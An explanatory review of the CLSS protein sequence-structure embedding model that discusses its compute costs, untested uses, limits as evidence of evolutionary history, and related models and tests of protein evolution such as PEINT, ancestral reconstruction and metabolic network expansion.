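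Computing the embeddings takes more work, and how much depends on the input. A sequence passes only through the small encoder, which occupies around 140 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. A structure has to go through ESM3's encoder, which has 1.4 billion parameters and occupies about 5.6 gigabytes, even though the CLSS team trained only 36 million parameters. For a large collection of new sequences, embedding the sequences directly therefore takes much less computation and avoids predicting a structure for each one.

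The frozen encoder, ESM3, adds less work for a group that wants to train its own version of CLSS. Because ESM3 doesn't change during training, the group could compute ESM3's averages for all 950,000 training domains once and store them in about 6 gigabytes. Each of the 80 passes through the data would then need only the small sequence encoder and the two linear layers.

### Inputs and uses not yet tested

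CLSS was trained only on domains as ECOD defines them, so its results are doubtful for whole chains and for domains defined by other rules, although tests with CATH domains suggest that moderate differences in boundaries do little harm. Its results are also doubtful for proteins without a stable shape, since a domain is by definition a part that folds.

Yanai and colleagues expect a joint embedding space to make new kinds of database searching, sequence alignment and protein engineering possible, but their paper doesn't test these uses. Searching is closest to ready, because the label prediction test already depended on finding good neighbours. But that test used only about 10,000 proteins, and a real search would cover millions, so an unrelated domain would have far more chances to rank highly.

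CLSS's output isn't suited to alignment because it reduces each domain to one vector, while an alignment program has to score every residue of one protein against every residue of the other. The sequence encoder computes numbers for each residue before averaging them, and these may well contain useful structural information. But the training loss depended only on the averages, so matching residues won't necessarily get similar numbers.

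For protein engineering, CLSS could at most help to judge designs, because it cannot turn a point on the map back into a sequence. Another program would have to propose sequences, and CLSS could then check whether each one lies close to the intended structure, which might catch a design with the wrong fold. It would be much less useful for choosing between single mutations, because replacing one residue in a domain of 200 normally changes the average only slightly, even when it destroys the protein's function.

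A more immediate use is to look for places where CLSS and the classifications disagree. A researcher could list the domains whose nearest neighbours mostly belong to a different X-group, then inspect the best cases by alignment. Yanai and colleagues suggest that such disagreements could point to connections between folds or to structures that have diverged. The disagreements could equally come from a wrong domain boundary, a poor structure prediction or a model error, so they are best treated as candidates to examine.

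## What the map can and cannot say about evolution

The cofactor map showed a pattern but not how it arose, and the same limitation applies to the whole map. Nearly every point is a domain from a present-day organism, and the distances between points show how similar the domains are. The map has no dates, ancestors or branching order, so the news description of CLSS as a model that maps billions of years of evolution is inaccurate. Similarity is still evidence of common descent, but the strength of that evidence depends on what else could have produced the similarity.

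### One distance, two possible histories

Adenosine deaminase, which breaks down a component of RNA, and isomaltase, which releases glucose from certain sugars, both have an α/β barrel at their core, a closed ring of eight strands surrounded by eight helices. SCOP and CATH put the two barrels in the same fold but in different superfamilies, so neither database treats their common descent as established. Biologists have long disagreed about whether all such barrels come from one ancestor.

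If CLSS places these two domains close together, the reason may be that they inherited the barrel from a common ancestor. But training pulls each sequence towards its own structure, and the two structures are alike, so CLSS could also place them close together if the barrel had evolved twice. Once the shared fold is known, closeness on the map therefore adds little evidence of common descent. As an invented example, if 90 percent of related barrel pairs and 60 percent of unrelated ones lie this close, someone who thought both histories equally likely should raise the probability of common descent from 50 percent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent.

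Joint training also makes convergent evolution harder to detect. Convergence is a serious possibility when two proteins have matching structures but different sequences. Yanai and colleagues report that in CLSS, distances between sequences have almost the same distribution as distances between structures. A match in both is therefore not two independent pieces of evidence. To find out whether the sequences differ, a researcher has to align the amino acids directly.

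The distances also don't indicate direction, because the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. The point halfway between two domains is not necessarily their ancestor. *Ancestral Sequences Cannot be Accurately Reconstructed via Interpolation* tested a similar idea with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses sequences into a few numbers and can turn the numbers back into sequences. The test simulated the evolution of proteins along a known tree, so the true ancestors were known, and interpolation did not recover them accurately. CLSS can't reconstruct ancestral sequences this way because it has no way to turn a point back into a sequence.

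Embedding distance is also a poor measure of time. Teraoka's zebrafish comparison illustrates this, although it used ESM-2 embeddings instead of CLSS. The paired proteins all began to diverge when the two species separated, so each pair has had about the same time to change. Yet Teraoka found greater divergence in parts of some proteins, including potassium channels and a receptor that responds to pollutants. Embedding distance depends on both how long ago two proteins separated and how fast they changed, so estimating either one from the distance requires further information.

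### The case for the map as evidence

The best argument for the map is that its distances agree with ECOD's H-groups. Curators based these groups on common descent, partly using evidence that CLSS never received.

But members of an H-group also tend to have more similar shapes, which could account for the result. A fairer test would compare pairs with the same TM-score, some from the same H-group and others from different X-groups. If the pairs from the same H-group were still closer in CLSS, the model would probably be using traces of common descent in the sequences. If there were no difference, the agreement with H-groups would add nothing to an ordinary structural comparison.

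Yanai and colleagues argue that because the map reproduces documented relationships even though CLSS was trained without the labels, its other distances are probably reasonable too. This argument is fair for similarity in general but weaker for ancient common descent, because the documented relationships are the ones experts could detect. Undocumented relationships are likely to be harder to detect, so success on the documented ones doesn't show how often CLSS would be right about the rest.

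The map can also help researchers choose what to study. A fragment that CLSS-sub places near a domain from another X-group, or two domains that CLSS places together but ECOD separates, may point to an undetected relationship. The map can't confirm the relationship, but it can reduce hundreds of millions of possible pairs to a list short enough for experts to examine.

### From the preprint to PNAS

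The team described its findings more boldly in the 2025 preprint than in PNAS. The preprint's abstract, as reproduced on PyPI, says that CLSS "reveals linkage between domains of seemingly separate lineages" and so significantly improves the understanding of evolutionary design. It also says that the model "refines expert knowledge" and highlights "transitional forms" that are hard to fit into a hierarchy.

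None of these claims is in the PNAS abstract, which says that the embeddings "recapitulate", or reproduce, the knowledge in ECOD and CATH. The published tests support this much better than the stronger claim that the embeddings refine that knowledge. A test that counts agreement with experts as success can't show that the model improves on their classifications. To show that, the team would need cases in which CLSS disagreed with a classification and later evidence supported CLSS.

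"Linkage" could mean similarity or shared ancestry, but next to "lineages" most readers will take it to mean ancestry. "Transitional forms" has a similar problem. A domain that lies between two groups on the map has features of both, but it need not be a stage through which one evolved into the other. It could equally be a recent descendant of one group that happens to resemble the other.

The PNAS paper doesn't explain the changes, and its discussion lists "evolutionary trajectory analysis" among the uses that a joint embedding space will ultimately allow. 何 likewise reports that the researchers expect CLSS to help reconstruct evolutionary trajectories. The press claim about billions of years therefore overstates what CLSS can do now.

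### What a model of time needs

Standard models of protein evolution start from the probability p(y | x, t) that a sequence x turns into a sequence y in time t. *Conditionally Site-Independent Neural Evolution of Antibody Sequences* (2026) gives the classical form,

p(y | x, t) = Πᵢ [exp(tQᵢ)] from xᵢ to yᵢ,

where the product runs over the positions i. The matrix Qᵢ lists how fast each amino acid changes into each of the others, and the matrix exponential converts these rates into probabilities over the time t. The time usually comes in units of expected substitutions per position. To convert it to years, researchers need a rate of change, which they often estimate from fossils that date the separation of two groups.

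To reconstruct ancestors, researchers also need a tree with a root and a length for each branch. *Towards coevolution-aware ancestral sequence reconstruction* (2026) describes the usual calculation, which starts with the known sequences at the tips and works towards the root. At each branching point, it computes how probable the sequences below that point would be if the ancestor had each of the twenty amino acids at a given position. At the root, this gives a probability for every amino acid at every position.

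A simplified model shows why these methods become weaker with age. If every amino acid changes into any other at the same rate, the probability that a position has the same amino acid in two sequences separated by d substitutions per position is

1/20 + (19/20) · exp(−20d/19).

The formula also gives the strength of the evidence for common descent, as a likelihood ratio. The ratio at each position is the probability of the two observed amino acids under common descent divided by their probability under separate origins. The ratio for a domain of 100 residues is the product of the ratios at all its positions. The last column below gives its typical value for two sequences that are related, assuming that d and the correct alignment are known.

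| Substitutions per position | Identical positions | Typical likelihood ratio for common descent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 10²² |
| 2 | 17% | 8,300 |
| 3 | 9% | 4 |
| 4 | 6% | 1.2 |

The sequence evidence for common ancestry is overwhelming at one substitution per position and almost gone at four. Real proteins retain evidence for longer because some positions hardly change, and comparing whole families also helps. But the substitution model shows how quickly the evidence can disappear, and this loss limits any method that uses sequences alone, including a neural network.

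The classical models also treat positions as independent, although a change at one position often affects which changes are tolerable at another (epistasis). According to *Conditionally Site-Independent Neural Evolution of Antibody Sequences*, popular classical models fail to produce good proteins over long branches because they ignore epistasis.

Other models include epistasis but leave out history. Potts models, for example, score how well the amino acids at different positions go together. *Learning Deep Phylogeny Through Epistasis-Aware Geometry* (2026) points out that they describe where evolution can occur but don't directly explain how it moved through sequence space. Many routes can connect the same two present-day sequences. CLSS also describes where domains lie relative to one another but has no information about the routes between them.

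### PEINT and simpler models with a time input

PEINT (Protein Evolution IN Time) is meant to account for both epistasis and time. According to Toolome's directory entry *PEINT*, the model takes a protein sequence and an evolutionary time and generates an evolved sequence. It uses a version of ESM-2 with 150 million parameters. The paper on PEINT appeared in *Nature* on 2 December 2026.

PEINT has an encoder that reads the starting sequence and a decoder that writes the new one residue by residue. Each choice can depend on the whole starting sequence and the residues already written, so a change at one position can influence later choices. The University of California's licensing notice, *PEINT (Protein Evolution IN Time)*, adds that the sequences don't need to be aligned first and that the branch length goes directly into the probability estimates. *MULTI-evolve Explorer* lists an earlier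 preprint whose title gives the main result, that deep models of this kind "generate realistic evolutionary trajectories".

Such a trajectory is a plausible course of evolution, but not necessarily the one that occurred. A hundred runs of PEINT from the same ancestral barrel could produce a hundred different descendants. Unlike CLSS, though, PEINT can give different results for the same starting sequence depending on how much time passes.

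A large neural network may not be necessary for this. *Nested birth-death processes are competitive with parameter-heavy neural networks* (Large and Holmes, 2026) extends TKF92, a classical model of substitutions, insertions and deletions, by allowing different parts of a protein to evolve in different ways. When tested on predicting aligned proteins from the Pfam database, the extended models were competitive with neural networks that take time as an input. They are also easier to interpret, because time enters them through an explicit mathematical process, whereas the neural networks have to learn time's effect.

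### Before the last universal common ancestor

Gene trees also have a limit. ELSI explains that comparing genes across all living things leads back to the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), a hypothetical organism that lived around 4 billion years ago. LUCA must already have had complex proteins to run a cell. Many of the links that would be most interesting on the CLSS map, such as those between whole folds, probably date from before LUCA, so an ordinary tree of species can't trace them.

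Tatsuya Corlett, Harrison Smith, Longo and two colleagues tried a different source of information in *The history of enzyme evolution embedded in metabolism*, which PNAS published on 18 August 2026. They used the order in which metabolism could have been built up. The general method, network expansion, can be illustrated with invented compounds:

1. Start with the compounds A and B, which were present without life.
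2. Find every reaction that needs only these. If A and B can combine to form C, then C belongs to the next layer.
3. Repeat with A, B and C. A reaction that turns C into D is now possible, so D belongs to the layer after that.

So an enzyme that makes C would have been useful before one that makes D. Corlett and colleagues applied this reasoning to 7,678 reactions among 4,294 compounds, with 4,331 enzymes and enzyme variants. They linked the enzymes to 396 folds from ECOD, sorted into six structure types. Most of the earliest enzymes in their model were α/β, whereas LUCA and modern organisms have enzymes of the other types as well. They also found that some new enzymes appeared after photosynthesis added oxygen to the air, but most of those that handle oxygen were adapted from existing ones.

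Unlike CLSS, this model gives an order of events, but it gives no dates. The order depends on which compounds the model starts with and on the assumption that early reactions used the same kinds of enzymes as they do today. If an α/β enzyme took over a reaction that an RNA molecule, a mineral or a different protein once catalysed, the model would place the enzyme's fold too early.

The result fits the cofactor split on the CLSS map, where α/β domains stand out for the same kind of chemistry. But the two studies aren't independent, because they share an author, use ECOD's folds, and depend on how present-day proteins take part in metabolism. A further test would be to colour only the α/β domains on the CLSS map by the metabolic layer in which each fold first appears. If neighbouring domains came from similar layers, the map would contain some information, beyond structure class, about the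 order in which folds appeared.

### How far proteins have moved from their origins

In a study led from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), also published in PNAS, Lada Isakova, Fyodor Kondrashov and colleagues asked why known proteins occupy so little of the space of possible sequences. According to OIST's *Identifying the limits of protein evolution*, they first described mathematically how much of that space known proteins take up. They then modelled the evolution of many natural protein families, predicted how many working sequences should exist for a given function, and compared the predictions with the known diversity.

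A family's starting sequence was by far the strongest limit on its evolution. Families have moved relatively little from their ancestors' sequences, and selection and epistasis mattered much less than Isakova had expected. This supports reading sequence similarity as a sign of common descent, because a family that has stayed near its origin will still resemble it. A gap between two clusters on a map of proteins doesn't show that no intermediate could work, because the gap may contain working proteins that evolution never reached.

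The simulations also suggest that LUCA's proteins couldn't all have come from a single sequence by mutation in the time available. Isakova concludes that small pieces of DNA must have been shuffled and recombined. This agrees with the searches for reused fragments and gives CLSS-sub a clearer purpose. It also makes a single tree of all domains doubtful, since a domain assembled from two pieces has two lines of descent. But the conclusion depends on a model of how fast proteins can diverge, and the simulations don't show which pieces recombined.

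### Whether language models learn evolution

CLSS might contain evolutionary information that nobody deliberately put there, if the language model it started from had learned some. One test of this is Arcadia Science's *Do protein language models understand evolution?* (2025), by Evan Kiefl, Isabel Nocedal and Ryan York. They used ESM-2 to score the plausibility of reconstructed ancestral sequences, which are not in its training data.

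Their two examples were human adenosine deaminase and yeast isomaltase, the barrel enzymes introduced at the start of this discussion. For each, they collected relatives, built a tree and reconstructed the most probable ancestor at each branching point. They did this separately for the two families, so the trees provide no evidence about whether the barrels are related.

The measure of plausibility was pseudo-perplexity. The program hides each residue in turn, averages the masked-prediction penalties over the sequence and raises e to that average. A model that gives all twenty amino acids equal probability scores 20, and one that is always certain and right scores 1. The results were mixed:

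- ESM-2 often found recent ancestors more plausible than their living descendants. Plausibility fell again for older ancestors, and the oldest ancestors of human adenosine deaminase scored worse than the human protein.
- Part of this preference came from common amino acids. Kiefl and colleagues made crude "consensus" ancestors by taking the most frequent amino acid at each position, and these often beat the living proteins too.
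- For isomaltase, the proper reconstructions almost always scored better than the consensus ones. For adenosine deaminase, this held only for recent ancestors, and the consensus often won for old ones.
- Small versions of ESM-2 showed much less difference between old and recent ancestors than large ones did.

The second and third findings matter most. If ESM-2 had learned only which amino acids are common, it should have rated the consensus as more plausible than the proper reconstructions. It rated many of the reconstructions as more plausible instead, which suggests that it has also learned which amino acids go together. This may not reflect evolutionary history, since a combination can be plausible simply because it makes a stable protein.

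The old ancestors are harder to interpret because their reconstructions are less certain. Across 1,032 sequences from both families, plausibility began to fall once the average confidence in a reconstruction dropped below about 85 percent. The lower scores may reflect poor reconstructions, or ESM-2 may give low scores to any sequence unlike those in its training data. Kiefl and colleagues leave this open and caution against drawing strong conclusions from two gene families. They also cite a 2025 preprint with a sceptical title, *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning*.

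The effect of model size is a reason for caution about CLSS, because its sequence encoder began as the 35-million-parameter ESM-2, the second smallest of the five versions tested. Contrastive training has since changed the encoder's weights, so the result doesn't apply directly. But there is little reason to assume that the original weights held much information about ancestry.

The findings also cast doubt on using a language model's plausibility scores to add direction to a map. That method assumes that evolution tends to move towards more plausible sequences, so the less plausible of two relatives is probably the older. Here the recent ancestors were often the more plausible ones. The bias of reconstructions towards common amino acids may explain this, but until someone rules that out, plausibility is an unreliable guide to age.

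### Testing the distances against known trees

None of the tests in the main text of the CLSS paper compares CLSS distances with a phylogenetic tree. Teraoka's test doesn't either, because it involves only two species. The comparison would be simple for a family such as adenosine deaminase, for which Kiefl and colleagues already have a tree. One could embed every sequence with CLSS-full and check whether pairs separated by longer branches have embeddings that are further apart.

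A stricter test would be whether the distances fit any tree. Four proteins A, B, C and D can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the two distances within its pairs. If the distances are lengths along a tree, the two largest sums must be equal. For example, if A and B are 0.2 apart, C and D are 0.2 apart, and all other pairs are 0.5 apart, the sums are 0.4, 1.0 and 1.0. These fit a tree with A and B on one side and C and D on the other. If the sums were 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, no tree would fit exactly. CLSS distances can't exceed 2, so large ones are compressed and would need rescaling before this test.

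The evolutionary trees of real protein families are estimates, so it would help to test CLSS on simulated families, whose true trees are known. *Modeling Protein Evolution with Generative Models* (2026) describes how to simulate a family along a chosen tree, with the number of mutation steps on each branch proportional to the branch's length. Such simulations would show at what depth in the tree CLSS distances stop following branch lengths, but only for the kinds of change the simulation includes. Simulated families usually keep one fold, so this wouldn't test the map's links between folds.

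*Learning constraints in protein evolution beyond known substitution frequencies* describes a task that could also test whether CLSS adds anything to a model of evolutionary change. Its models use relatives such as the red squirrel to predict which substitutions occurred on the branch leading to the mountain beaver, whose own sequence serves only to check the prediction. If one ran the same task with CLSS's per-residue numbers in place of those from ESM-2, better predictions would show that the structural training had helped.

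### What would support an ancient link

If CLSS places two families from different X-groups close together and someone proposes that they share an ancestor, the evidence for that has to come from outside the map. A natural next step is to build a tree for each family, reconstruct each family's ancestor, and compare the two ancestors. Their shared fold means researchers can match positions by superimposing structures, without choosing the alignment that makes the sequences look most alike.

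If the families are related, their ancestors should resemble each other more than the living proteins do, because less time separates them. In the simplified model above, suppose that each ancestor is one substitution per position from its living descendants and one from the other ancestor. The living proteins are then three substitutions per position apart and agree at 9 percent of positions, while the ancestors agree at 38 percent. If each reconstruction is right at 85 percent of positions, the reconstructions would still agree at about 29 percent. If the families arose separately, the ancestors should agree no more often than chance, and they should be less alike than the living proteins if the sequences later converged.

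The main danger is the bias towards common amino acids, which can make two unrelated ancestors look alike. As a control, researchers would need to run the same comparison on families that are almost certainly unrelated. They could also embed the ancestors with CLSS, but a shorter distance between them would need the same control. It would also be weaker evidence than similarity between their amino acid sequences, because CLSS already places similar folds close together.

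A link between two families would be more convincing if many members of both supported it, and if their shared features included some not required by the fold or the function. It would be less convincing if it depended on one unusual domain, as the link between P-loop NTPases and Rossmann enzymes depends on HPr kinase, or if the only shared residues were those needed to hold a cofactor. A model such as PEINT could help by estimating the ratio between the probability of a sequence from one family given a sequence from the other and its probability on its own, using the evolutionary time between them that fits best. This ratio would have to be clearly higher than for unrelated families with the same fold.

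Evidence against a link is harder to obtain. If the two ancestors match no better than expected by chance, the families may have separate origins, or they may have diverged so long ago that their sequences no longer show a common origin. At four substitutions per position, these possibilities are almost indistinguishable under the simplified model. A convincing case for separate origins would need positive evidence, such as signs that each family grew from a different fragment into the same fold.
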